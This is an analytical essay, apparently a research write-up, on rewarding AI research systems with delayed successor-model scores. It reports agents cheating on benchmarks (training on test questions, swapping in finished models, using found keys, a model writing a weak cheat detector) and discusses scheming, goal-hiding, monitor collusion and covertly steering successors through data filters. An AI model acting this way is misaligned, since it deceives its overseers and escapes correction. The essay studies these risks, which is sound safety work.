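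Liu and colleagues then tested the agents from those exercises on harder software repairs. The starting agent solved 16.7% of them, the one from the Huxley-Gödel Machine 13.3%, and the new one 26.7%. They ran few repeats, so chance could account for part of the gaps. The Huxley-Gödel Machine took later results into account by counting descendants, but every descendant took the same kind of test, and the result didn't transfer to the harder repairs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, an agent developed on one set of repairs also did better than its ancestor on repairs it had never seen.

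The second follow-up changes the test during the search. In *who evaluates the evaluator*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) found that a long search with a fixed evaluator stalls because all the good agents end up looking alike. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine develops new evaluators alongside the agents. At set checkpoints, it replaces an evaluator if a new one does better on examples with known answers. It then erases every score the old evaluator gave and reranks the families. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking.

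If a laboratory that stores rewards for months improves its evaluation in May, the rewards it gave in January still reflect the old evaluation, and the research system has already learned from them. The Red Queen Gödel Machine can erase a score from its records, but a laboratory can't as easily remove an update from a model's weights. Agents that wrote papers gained the most from the changing evaluators. Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of their papers, compared with 21.8% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, though that reviewer accepted relatively few papers. On mathematical proofs, the gains were small and appeared only in longer searches.

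### Cheating on the trained model's score

Some of the systems found ways to score well without doing the intended work. During early development, Si and colleagues several times saw ideas that changed the small language model to give it access to the words it was supposed to predict. They then fixed the evaluation settings and made the model predict one word at a time. In one of the competitions that Yang and colleagues used, the task was to learn which phrase in a tweet expresses its sentiment. The agent settled on a program that did no learning and picked a phrase by applying the scoring formula directly to the test tweets.

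*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents can raise another model's score. Each agent had ten hours, one graphics processor and internet access to improve one of four small models on one of seven tests. The rules forbade agents to train on the test questions, change the scoring program or train any model except the one they received. In the March 2026 results, the best agent reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their makers had trained. On single tests, agents sometimes did better than the makers. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version, which also has to be good at many other things. No rule forbids such specialisation, but a laboratory that rewarded a system for one score would be rewarding specialisation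 too.

Some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions, downloading the makers' finished models instead of training their own, or using access keys they happened to find to generate training data without permission. A language model checks for cheating, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) remarks that several of the benchmark's rules are so specific that they look like patches added after early trials.

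PostTrainBench tests agents without training them, so these agents cheated although nobody was updating their weights for the score. The published averages give a rough idea of what such updates would add. Suppose an agent can hand in a maker's model and score 51.1, or work honestly and score 23.2, and the judge catches the swap with probability p. Cheating pays better on average if:

(1 − p) · 51.1 + p · 7.5 > 23.2

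This holds whenever p is below about 0.64. A judge that missed four swaps in ten would train the agent to cheat, because the penalty for being caught is mild. Scoring caught runs below 7.5 would weaken that incentive. A laboratory that discovers the cheating only after June would already have reinforced it.

### From minutes to months

The outer loops that changed weights needed a great many inner loops. The last column of the table shows how long a laboratory would take to train that many successors at three a year.

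| Experiment | What the inner loop trains | Time for one inner loop | Inner loops | At three a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zweiger and colleagues, passages | A copy of the same model | 30–45 seconds, with testing | About 500 | 170 years |
| Danau5tin | A model of 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights | One short training run | About 1,750 | 580 years |
| Si and colleagues, small language model | A model of 124 million weights | 25 minutes | About 8,700 | 2,900 years |

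The small experiments also made proposals easy to compare. Each inner loop tested one proposal, and hundreds of loops could start from the same point, so the outer loop never had to separate the effects of 200 changes. These experiments show that a model can learn from its successors' scores when each score reflects a single proposal, but nobody has shown this for a successor with many contributors.

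The delay also differs in kind, because a research system waiting for June's score would have five months to affect the test. None of these experiments gave a system that opportunity. In SEAL, the researchers scored the trained copy before they updated the model that wrote its training text.

None of these studies measured how far into the future the trained system's goals extend. SEAL's model might have learned a habit of writing short factual statements, or to aim for an accurate copy, and either would have raised the score. The researchers discarded each copy after testing it, so even a model with plans for later copies would have had little chance to act on them. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to offer the trained system a choice in which a better score now makes a later model worse. No one has yet done this with a system trained this way.

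## Could the system's goals reach further than the reward does?

A research system rewarded for June's scores has a reason to care about June, but it might come to care about later models as well. Suppose it learns to propose lenient filters, which improve the June successor. It might want a high score in June, or for every future model to be good, or for future models to resemble it. All of these goals lead to the same proposal in January and therefore the same update in June.

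The goal the system ends up with depends on generalisation, meaning how a trained model behaves in situations its training did not cover. Researchers have not tested this directly, but they have argued about it from how training works and measured related tendencies in other models.

### How much concern for later models would training remove?

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes an agent's concern for the future with a weight:

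V = λ(t) · r

Here r is the reward from an outcome at time t, λ(t) is the weight the agent gives to outcomes at that time, and V is how much the agent values the outcome. Suppose the research system gives a weight of 1 to outcomes up to June and a smaller weight, w, to later outcomes. It can choose between two filters.

| Filter | Effect on June's score | Effect on later models |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0 |
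| B | +2 | +4 |

The system values A at 3 and B at 2 + 4w, so it prefers B if w is above 0.25. Choosing B earns it one less point of reward in June, and the update discourages whatever led to that choice. But once w falls below 0.25, the system chooses A and earns the same reward as a system with no interest in later models. To push w below 0.01, training would need choices where giving up one point in June gains 100 later.

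Ordinary research may offer few choices between helping the June successor and helping later models, since a filter that improves the first usually helps the others too. A late reward could therefore leave in place a weak concern for later models, which is enough to decide between options that earn the same score in June.

### Why a goal might have no end date

Carlsmith gives a simple reason to expect goals that outlast the reward. Goals have no time limit unless something adds one. A model that gets five minutes for a maths problem may learn the goal of solving it, which doesn't expire after five minutes. A research system could likewise learn the goal of making models better. Training would have to add the condition "but only until June", but that condition rarely affects which filter is best, so the reward would rarely favour learning it.

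During training, a model's natural unit of time might be the token or the step of work rather than the calendar day, and Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that extend past the incentivized episode more likely. A late reward probably widens the mismatch between the model's time and calendar time. The research system works for a day in January, and the laboratory fills in the score five months later, so nothing in the session corresponds to those five months. The system might learn to aim for "the next model" without attaching a date.

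A long-term goal could also emerge when a model reflects on what it wants. It might start with various habits and impulses that favour good successors, then conclude that it really wants the best possible models for all time. Carlsmith compares this to people who adopt very long-term goals after studying moral philosophy, but doesn't put much weight on the comparison. Many people never reflect this way, and many who do still choose short-term goals.

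The main reply is that training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers the reward. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model has five minutes to work on a maths problem, but spends them writing to ask the world to solve it within the next century, and earns a low reward. Designers can deliberately create such choices by offering a model fewer gold coins now in exchange for more later, and penalising it if it accepts. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it does, a model that wants coins for all time may refuse the offer so that training doesn't change its goal. A research system would probably understand its situation early, since its job is to train models.

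Training might create a long-term goal because the goal makes a model perform well. A model with a slightly wrong short-term goal loses some reward, whereas one with a goal in the distant future may try hard to score well so that nobody changes it. But gradient descent moves in tiny steps that each have to increase the reward, and slightly lengthening a model's time horizon may not do that. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with family could make them devote their life to the far future. But he doesn't rule out the equivalent in a model, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve have been wrong before, as with the evolution of eyes.

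### What a longer episode adds

These arguments apply to a same-day reward too. Carlsmith also suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, although they add no direct pressure towards such goals. With longer episodes, the model gets into the habit of reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. It may also think more about events after the episode, which would give it more of them to form goals about, though Carlsmith calls this especially speculative.

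How much these habits matter depends on how the model works inside. If its goals are separate from its general ability to achieve goals, the model can immediately apply all of that ability to a new long-term goal, and the habits add little. If they are not separate, the model can't pursue a long-term goal well until it has also learned to notice distant consequences and plan for them. A June reward would teach those skills and so remove an obstacle to pursuing long-term goals.

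Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about what happens within a year is more likely to ignore the time limit altogether than one trained to care about the next five minutes. Carlsmith can't find a justification for this. Even if training favours simple goals, that wouldn't clearly explain the difference, because "five minutes" isn't obviously simpler than "a month".

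### What if the reward took six months?

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doesn't expect current training to produce ambitious long-term goals, because it is too short. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah agreed that it would be easy for developers to accidentally train models to deceive. But Shah expects reinforcement learning to cover "a week or a month at most", and so predicts models that cheat to get a high score at the end of the week. Taking over the world would make sense only for a model with much longer-term goals.

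Delaying the reward until June would change the premise of this argument, even if each research session still lasted one day. Shah's reasoning would then predict a system that seeks a high score in June by any means that would work by then, including plans too slow for a week-long run. For example, the system could hide a shortcut in the training code in January and have it accepted as a standard tool by the time the laboratory evaluates the successor. If the laboratory starts new sessions every day, some reward is always six months away, so a system that cared about all of its sessions would never reach a final deadline.

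Laboratories don't publish how long they wait before rewarding a model's work. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its long-running models may act on their own for days or weeks, but the company could score parts of that work much sooner.

Another objection to Shah's argument applies however short the training is. People plan far beyond any reward they have experienced. In an online discussion, one AI safety researcher gives the example of a ten-year-old with a thirty-year career plan. On this view, an agent that can imagine a distant result and likes the idea of it may pursue it, regardless of the delays it experienced in training. The researcher applies this argument to possible future AI that learns more like a brain, and is less confident that it applies to language models trained with current methods.

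The child example shows that a planner can plan further ahead than it has lived. But children hear about careers from adults, and evolution shaped what appeals to them, so the plan doesn't come from the child's own rewards alone. Language models also learn about long-term plans from human text, so the objection could apply to them. Shah accepts that a model trained to deceive on short tasks might also deceive on long ones, but denies that we should expect this by default. The disagreement is mostly about how likely this is, and neither side estimates the probability.

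### Reward for one episode or for every copy

The research system might care about reward itself more than about good models. An *on-episode* reward-seeker wants reward only for its current episode. A *beyond-episode* reward-seeker wants it for a larger "self", such as every copy of the model that shares its weights. Only a beyond-episode reward-seeker would have a reason to leave a loophole in the laboratory's code for next year's sessions to exploit.

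A post from March 2026 compares on-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers, and its main author gives tentative odds for models in the near future. Given that a model is a reward-seeker, the odds are 55% that it is the on-episode kind, 25% that it is the beyond-episode kind and hides its wider goal during training to keep that goal from being changed, and 20% that it is the beyond-episode kind and doesn't hide it. Because the odds assume a reward-seeker, they don't imply a 45% chance that any given model will care about reward beyond the episode.

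The post gives several reasons to take the wider goal seriously. Text on the internet usually treats an AI as a single entity with one name, and companies train models to have a consistent character, so a model may start out thinking of all its copies as itself. In one test, a model that researchers had trained to cheat was asked to write a detector for cheating, and it deliberately wrote a weak one, even though nobody was going to use the detector on its current task. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also wants developers to keep using the model, so it has a reason to pass their inspections.

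However, a model with the wider goal loses reward when episodes affect each other. Some developers train a model to confess, in a separately rewarded episode, whether it cheated on an earlier task. A model that wants its other copies to keep cheating may hide its own cheating and lose the reward for honesty. The author also doubts that models will soon be good at hiding their goals, and thinks a model's idea of itself is easy to change. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, as if it were that one conversation and not the whole model.

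The two kinds of reward-seeker differ only in whose reward they care about, so a small change could turn one into the other. Training could narrow a model's concern to its own episode, but notes passed between copies could widen it again after training.

Rewarding the research system for its successor's performance would remove part of the pressure that favours on-episode goals. If every session that contributed to the June successor receives that model's score, a session loses no reward by helping another, and training encourages the system to treat them as one project. Training would still penalise a session for weakening the June successor to help next year's.

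### When thousands of sessions share a score

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode can span many sessions, because their combined work can determine one reward. Carlsmith's definition measures an episode by how far into the future consequences still count, while this one measures it by how many actions share a reward. A reward for June's successor makes the episode larger on both measures.

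The number of actions matters because seizing control of the reward takes work. A reward-seeker that builds one small training task and is scored immediately has little chance of doing that before the reward arrives. If it treats months of work by many copies as one episode, it has far more opportunities. Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at once in August. If a laboratory ran that many for 150 days and rewarded them all with the same successor's score, the episode would contain 4.5 million agent-days of work.

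A shared score could also make it harder to use one copy of a model to monitor another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that a reward-seeking monitor would usually report a cheating copy, since it earns reward for accurate reports and gains nothing from the other copy's success. But if both copies receive June's score, a monitor that reported a trick for raising that score would lower its own reward. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to reward monitors separately, without using the successor's score.

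Redwood Research suggests giving such systems small tasks with separate goals, which limits the harm each one can do but makes them work together less well. Rewarding them for a successor's score undermines this separation, because it ties even the smallest task to the laboratory's largest goal. However, each session's contribution to the score may be too small to distinguish from chance, so training might teach a single session little about working with the others.

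### When influence is part of the job

Reward-seekers belong to a wider group that Redwood Research calls *fitness-seekers*, whose goals centre on whatever makes training or developers select them. The group also includes *influence-seekers*, which want to shape how the AI behaves once it is in use, even if that means giving up reward now. Most influence-seekers would care only about the current round of selection or the current deployment, but one that wanted influence for decades would be closer to a schemer.

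Developers can try to tell reward-seekers from influence-seekers with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control of its own reward inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believes the offer sets its reward to the maximum, even though developers will then reject it. An influence-seeker declines because its goal is to stay in use. Redwood Research warns that repeatedly discarding models that fail such tests may select for influence-seekers or schemers.

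A research system changes training data as part of its normal work, so it could influence its successors without doing anything that looks unusual. In most other jobs, a model would have to do something out of the ordinary, such as tampering with training data it has no reason to touch. Suppose two data filters would give the June successor the same score, but one keeps more text written by the research system's own model, so the successor picks up more of that model's habits. A system trying to influence its successors would choose that filter. The June update would reward both choices equally, and the filter would look ordinary to a reviewer.

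Reward-seekers would have reasons to shape the successor too. Redwood Research finds it somewhat reassuring that many fitness-seekers would not bother to cause safety failures in later models, since they don't care what happens years ahead. But with a June reward, the first of those models falls within the period they care about. A reward-seeker might make the successor better at spotting test questions if that raised the successor's score. The laboratory could then see the same change to the training data whether the system wanted reward in June or lasting influence.

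Redwood Research adds that even a small long-term motive could do considerable damage, because influencing a later model often means giving up little or no reward. When two choices have equal June scores, for example, a small w decides between them. But one session may not have much influence, because its filter is one of perhaps 200 changes, and other people and systems choose the rest. The risk would be larger if many copies of the system preferred the same kind of successor.

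### Acting on rewards that may come later

A system can also act on a reward it expects, even if that reward never arrives. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers who care about the distant future might behave like schemers because they expect future AIs to take over and reward past models that helped. Whoever ends up in power could easily do this by finding records of the old work and training on them with high rewards. Training would discourage the behaviour only if the behaviour lowered the rewards that the system does receive.

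If a system values reward without any upper limit, even a 1% chance of 1,000 points is worth 10 points to it, more than the 3 it might earn from the June successor. A system that stops caring about reward above some level would be less easily tempted by that chance. Redwood Research says it is plausible but quite uncertain that a model might respond to an adversary who never communicates with it.

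Successor-based training could make such an expectation more reasonable. If a laboratory stores the January log and assigns the reward in June, the system learns that later events can change the reward for old work. It doesn't learn that June is the last possible date, or that only the laboratory can change the reward. Redwood Research suggests that developers might delete the records of monitoring sessions so that nobody could reward those exact sessions later, but a laboratory that wants to reward research in June has to keep the records of that research.

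Developers could try to train systems to respond only to rewards from the developers. They could also give a system most of what it wants now, as long as it appears to cooperate, so that an outsider's promise has less appeal. Redwood Research sees some use for long-term measurements, because they let developers reward things they can't measure immediately. But it thinks rewards based on these measurements should probably not make up most of a system's incentives, since they could make the system more open to long-term manipulation and make successful cheating more catastrophic.

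### What measurements of reward-seeking show

The best measurements so far test whether a model follows what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated program that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader rewards one style of code and that users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer the opposite, while the other copy read the reverse. The researchers used documents because a capable model may recognise a direct statement about what the grader rewards as a test.

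They then measured how often each copy used the style:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader prefers its opposite

Without the opposing preference, a model might assume that users want whatever the grader wants. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

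In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. Some copies had read that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others had read the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
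| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The extra training on documents could have had side effects, although comparing two copies with opposite beliefs removes some of them. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, and found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's summary of the work, reports a much smaller change in a second model trained to cheat, whose tendency to cheat was weaker.

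Newer models show related signs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader doesn't prove that a model is trying to please it. More recently, Cawley described a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, 2026). That is good news about their behaviour, but a reward-seeker would also cheat less if it expected graders to catch it.

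Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that Anthropic has also made a reward-seeking model on purpose, to find out how badly it might behave. Researchers can use such a model to study what reward-seekers do, but not to estimate how often ordinary training produces them.

There is less evidence on how far into the future models care about outcomes. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) estimated how much models discount the future when prompted to focus on the future and when prompted to focus on the present. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok3-mini came close to adjusting their discounting to match the prompts. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more when told to focus on it. These models are now old, and their answers to prompts may be weak evidence about the goals that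 months of delayed rewards would create.

The o3 experiments don't settle this either, because they can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to achieve something later. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, Højmark's team writes that current reward-seeking models probably want approval for its own sake. The team proposes testing this by changing what a model believes about whether graders can affect its long-term goal. If the model tries to please only the graders it believes can affect that goal, it probably wants something beyond their approval.

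## Can early measurements stand in for the late outcome?

A laboratory that rewards its research system for June's scores gives the system five months to influence them. It could avoid this by rewarding a proxy, an early measurement used in place of the late outcome. Proxies include January's test on two tiny models, the error of a half-finished training run, a benchmark score, and a forecast of a large model's results from several small ones. All of these are available soon enough to train on. The laboratory needs to know how well they predict the late outcome, and whether they still predict it once a system has learned to improve them.

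### Extending small results to a large model

Researchers commonly track a language model's training by its prediction error on text it has not seen. The error tends to fall along a smooth curve, known as a *scaling law*, as training uses more computing power:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

L is the error and C is the computing power. E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, A is how far L is above E when C is 1, and α sets how quickly that gap shrinks as C grows. The laboratory trains a few small models, finds the values of A, α and E that best fit their errors, and puts the large model's computing power into the formula to predict its error.

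Suppose it tests a strict and a lenient data filter this way, with three small runs each. The smallest run uses 1 unit of computing power, and the planned model will use 10,000.

| Computing power | Error with strict filter | Error with lenient filter | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.150 | Strict |
| 10 | 2.562 | 2.625 | Strict |
| 100 | 2.316 | 2.329 | Strict |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.100 | 2.070 | Lenient |

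With the strict filter, the error falls by 0.438 in the first tenfold step and by 0.246 in the second. The first drop is 1.78 times the second, so each tenfold step divides the gap above E by 1.78, which makes α 0.25. If later drops keep shrinking at that rate, they add up to 0.316, so E is 2.316 − 0.316 = 2.000. Two more tenfold steps reduce the gap from 0.316 to 0.100, so the forecast is 2.100. The same calculation for the lenient filter gives an E of 1.950 and a forecast of 2.070. The curves cross at 256 units, beyond anything the laboratory has trained.

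The strict filter won every actual run, so a reward based on those runs would favour it. The forecast favours the lenient filter, but a small amount of noise could change that. If the lenient filter's third result had been 0.01 higher by chance, the same calculation would have put its E at 2.000 and forecast a tie.

Such forecasts can depend on an assumption about the final error, E. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares two network designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through each layer. Pre-norm is known to do better in large models. Extrapolating from the small runs reproduces this advantage only if we assume that both designs have the same final error.

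### How often small-scale rankings survive

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models to test how well small runs identify the best training data. They used 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three random seeds. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the winner at a small size also won at 1 billion weights. At 150 million weights, it did in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

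Eight kinds of scaling-law forecast did no better than a ranking at one size for the same computing power. A forecast can anticipate two scaling curves crossing, which a ranking at one size can't, but errors in the fitted curves probably cancelled that advantage. Magnusson and colleagues saw frequent crossings in their data and found it hard to tell real ones from noise.

The choice of test also mattered. ARC Easy, a set of science questions, gave a consistent ranking with about 100,000 times less computing power than the largest models needed. Rankings from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than guesses until the largest models were partly trained. On two programming tests that small models mostly fail, the choices went from near chance to 80% accurate when models were scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer instead of the number of answers they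 got right.

A reward that picks the right winner 80% of the time would be useful if its mistakes were random, because they would average out over many sessions. But some mistakes are systematic, as they would be if tiny models always did better with the wrong filter. Repeating January's test would then make the laboratory more confident in that filter.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (*Repetition Mismatch*, 2026) found one cause of systematic mistakes. They mixed a small, high-quality collection, such as 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, with plentiful web text and looked for the best proportions. A short training run can draw heavily on the small collection without repeating it much. A run 16 times as long with the same proportions makes 16 times as many passes through the collection, and the model learns less from each repeat.

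For a model of 1.17 billion weights, the share of web text chosen using the short run was off by 85 percentage points. When Zhou and colleagues also cut the collection to a sixteenth of its size, so that data was repeated as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points. But at 30 million weights, the same correction increased the error from 25 points to 55.

Rankings can change even between two small models. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million weights did better with 36 repeats of a Wikipedia-based collection than with 24, but a model with 80 million weights did better with 24, by 0.139 nats.

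Other results on data are more encouraging. In *Olmix* (2026), the ranking of data mixtures from models of 30 million weights had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from models of 1 billion, though the correlation was only 0.73 for models of 1 million. Scaling laws can also account for how the best mixture changes with model size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) used small runs to forecast a mixture for a model of 700 million weights, and that mixture did better than the one that was best at 200 million.

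The settings of a small test can also decide its result. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a well-known text collection with a version that had more duplicates removed. The original won at one ordinary learning rate but lost at a slightly higher one. Researchers usually use the same learning rate for every collection to be fair, but each collection has its own best rate, and a laboratory will tune the rate for its large model anyway. When the learning rate was thirty times lower than usual, the small models' ranking of 23 data recipes had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models of 1 billion weights. A laboratory that rewards a research system for results on a small test should therefore set the learning rate itself, because a system that could choose the rate might win with an inferior data filter.

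An optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, may give a smaller gain in larger models even if it keeps its ranking. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned eleven optimisers and found that the best ones trained models of 0.1 billion weights up to 1.4 times as fast as the standard method, AdamW, but models of 1.2 billion weights only 1.1 times as fast. A reward proportional to the small model's speed gain would give the inventor four times as much as the larger model's gain justifies.

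Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimisers could change near the end of a run, when the learning rate falls, so comparing error curves partway through may identify the wrong optimiser as best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports almost the same ranking at 124 million and 210 million weights, but that difference in size is small compared with the difference between a test model and a product.

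A research system may keep relying on a finding that no longer holds. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, an AI agent found that Mixup, which trains a network on blends of images, lowered the score on a small benchmark by 0.68 points. On a harder benchmark with a larger network, Mixup raised the score by 0.77 points. The agent had carried over its old settings and rechecked them only when a person told it to.

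A forecast can be close on average and still be useless for choosing between options. In one experiment with recommender models in *Predictable Scaling* (2026), the forecasts had a reasonably low average error, but their ranking had almost no correlation with the true ranking (0.006). A laboratory that wants to reward the better of two filters therefore has to check the rankings as well as the errors. Small models alone aren't enough for this check because, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out, only further experiments at a larger scale can show whether a small-scale result carries over.

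### Combining several early measures

Economists and medical researchers face the same delay when they study lifetime earnings or survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one forecast of a long-term effect. They first take records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and fit a formula that predicts one from the other. They then apply the formula to a new experiment that has only the early measures. The difference between the average forecasts for the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect. With two measures and a simple linear formula, it is:

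estimated late effect = γ₁ · (change in measure 1) + γ₂ · (change in measure 2)

Each γ is the amount by which the predicted late outcome rises, in the old records, for each extra point on that measure.

One test of the method used data from a Californian job-training programme that had followed people for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. An estimate based only on employment in the first six quarters was 11.7 points, which was too high because much of the early gain later faded. An index combining employment, earnings and welfare payments over the same six quarters gave an estimate of 6.1 points. With only one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points.

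The method requires that the experiment assign the treatment at random, or effectively at random, and that the early measures predict the late outcome in the new experiment as they did in the old records. Its key condition, *surrogacy*, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. This means that once those measures are known, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict the late outcome.

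The data filter fails this condition. Suppose the late outcome is users' satisfaction in September, and the early measures are a general knowledge test and a coding test. In the laboratory's records, a point on the first goes with 0.6 points of satisfaction and a point on the second with 0.2. The filter raises the knowledge score by 2 points and the coding score by 1, so the index forecasts a gain of:

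0.6 · 2 + 0.2 · 1 = 1.4

But the filter also discards informal English. The resulting misunderstandings lower satisfaction by 3 points without affecting either test, so the true effect is 1.4 − 3 = −1.6 points. Adding a third measure, of how well the model reads informal English, could fix the index. Without that measure, January's data would not reveal the problem. Athey and colleagues prove that their conditions cannot be tested when the new experiment lacks the late outcome and the old records don't show who was treated.

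Fitting an index of early measures from experiments alone takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has measures, according to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), whose *Evaluating for the Long Term* drew on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. At three successors a year, an index of nine measures would need at least three years of records, even if each successor counted as a clean experiment.

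The laboratory could instead fit the index to ordinary records, but these may mislead it. For instance, years with more computing power probably have both better test scores and happier users, which would make the tests look more important than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes can lead to the *surrogate paradox*, in which a change improves the early measure but worsens the late outcome.

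Such reversals are rare on online platforms. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time, according to Sigerson and colleagues. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) argues that such a company gains more from running more short tests than from measuring long-term effects directly.

Reversals are more common in some cases, including changes to content quality, which look uncomfortably similar to the data filter. Facebook once reduced the role of quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues also point out that platforms stop obviously bad experiments early, which leaves less evidence on how well early measures predict harm.

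### Updating the forecast as news arrives

A laboratory can also start with a forecast and revise it. In a *bandit problem*, a system repeatedly chooses among options and sees results only for those it chose. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) studied such a problem at Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be playing 60 days later. Their method starts with a forecast based on earlier podcasts and revises it each day as listening data arrives. To choose a podcast, it draws a plausible value for each one from its current estimates and picks the highest, so it still tries podcasts whose value is uncertain.

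In a simple version for the filter, the laboratory uses a weighted average. It starts with an estimate of 0 for the filter's late effect and gives that estimate a weight of 1. More precise new results get more weight.

- January's small test shows +2 and has a weight of 1. The estimate becomes (1 · 0 + 1 · 2) / 2 = 1.
- June's evaluation shows 0 and has a weight of 4. The estimate becomes (2 · 1 + 4 · 0) / 6 ≈ 0.33.
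- September's complaints suggest −2 and have a weight of 4. The estimate becomes (6 · 0.33 − 4 · 2) / 10 = −0.6.

This assumes that the errors in the three results are independent. Spotify's version instead learns from past data how each day's listening relates to later days.

In simulations with 200 podcasts, a system that measured only whether listeners came back the next day kept making poor choices. One that waited for complete results learned nothing for 60 days. A third system, which updated daily, did almost as well as one given all 60 days of results in advance. Spotify then tried this third system on real users. For newly released podcasts, the number of days people listened per recommendation rose by more than 50% compared with the version that waited.

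The method depended on good starting expectations, which came from the complete listening histories of 200 earlier podcasts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these with uninformative ones, the method no longer did better than waiting. A laboratory with only a few past successor models to learn from would be closer to having uninformative expectations.

The laboratory also has to choose which estimate to use as the reward. If it uses January's estimate of 1 and never revises the reward, the reward is final in January. If it updates the reward whenever the estimate changes, the reward stays provisional and the incentivized episode lasts until September.

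### What the laboratory gains by closing the reward early

Giving the final reward in January shortens the incentivized episode to the research session, so a plan to tamper with the evaluation in May brings no reward, even if it works. But the laboratory can no longer use June's result to reward the lenient filter, or September's complaints to penalise a harmful one.

The proxy also has to stay fixed. Suppose the laboratory refits its index every June and uses the new version to reward the same research system. If the system's work in January produced a successor that was good at coding and popular with users, the refitted index might give coding more weight. That would change the system's later rewards, so the incentivized episode would again extend to June. One session would usually have little influence on the index's weights, but thousands of sessions in which the system behaved the same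 way might have more. The laboratory could keep the old index for existing systems and use the new one only for systems it trains from scratch.

### Why optimising a proxy can break it

An early measurement usually predicts the late outcome because something else causes both. Good training data, for example, raises a small model's test score and makes the large model more useful. A system that looks for any way to raise the score may find one that doesn't involve better data, so the score can rise without the large model becoming more useful. People often call this Goodhart's law.

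Suppose that one of 100 proposed filters lets through text that resembles the questions on the small test, so it scores 5 points even though its true value is zero. The other 99 don't have this flaw. Their true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds a chance error of the same size. The correlation between test score and true value is about 0.67 across all 100 filters and 0.71 across the 99, so someone doing a routine check of the proxy would hardly notice the difference.

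However, the laboratory rewards the filter with the highest score, not a random one. The best-scoring honest filter would typically score about 3.5 points and be worth about 1.8. Its score would exceed its worth because picking the highest score favors lucky results, but the laboratory would still gain from the choice. The dishonest filter scores 5, though, so it would usually win, and the laboratory would gain nothing.

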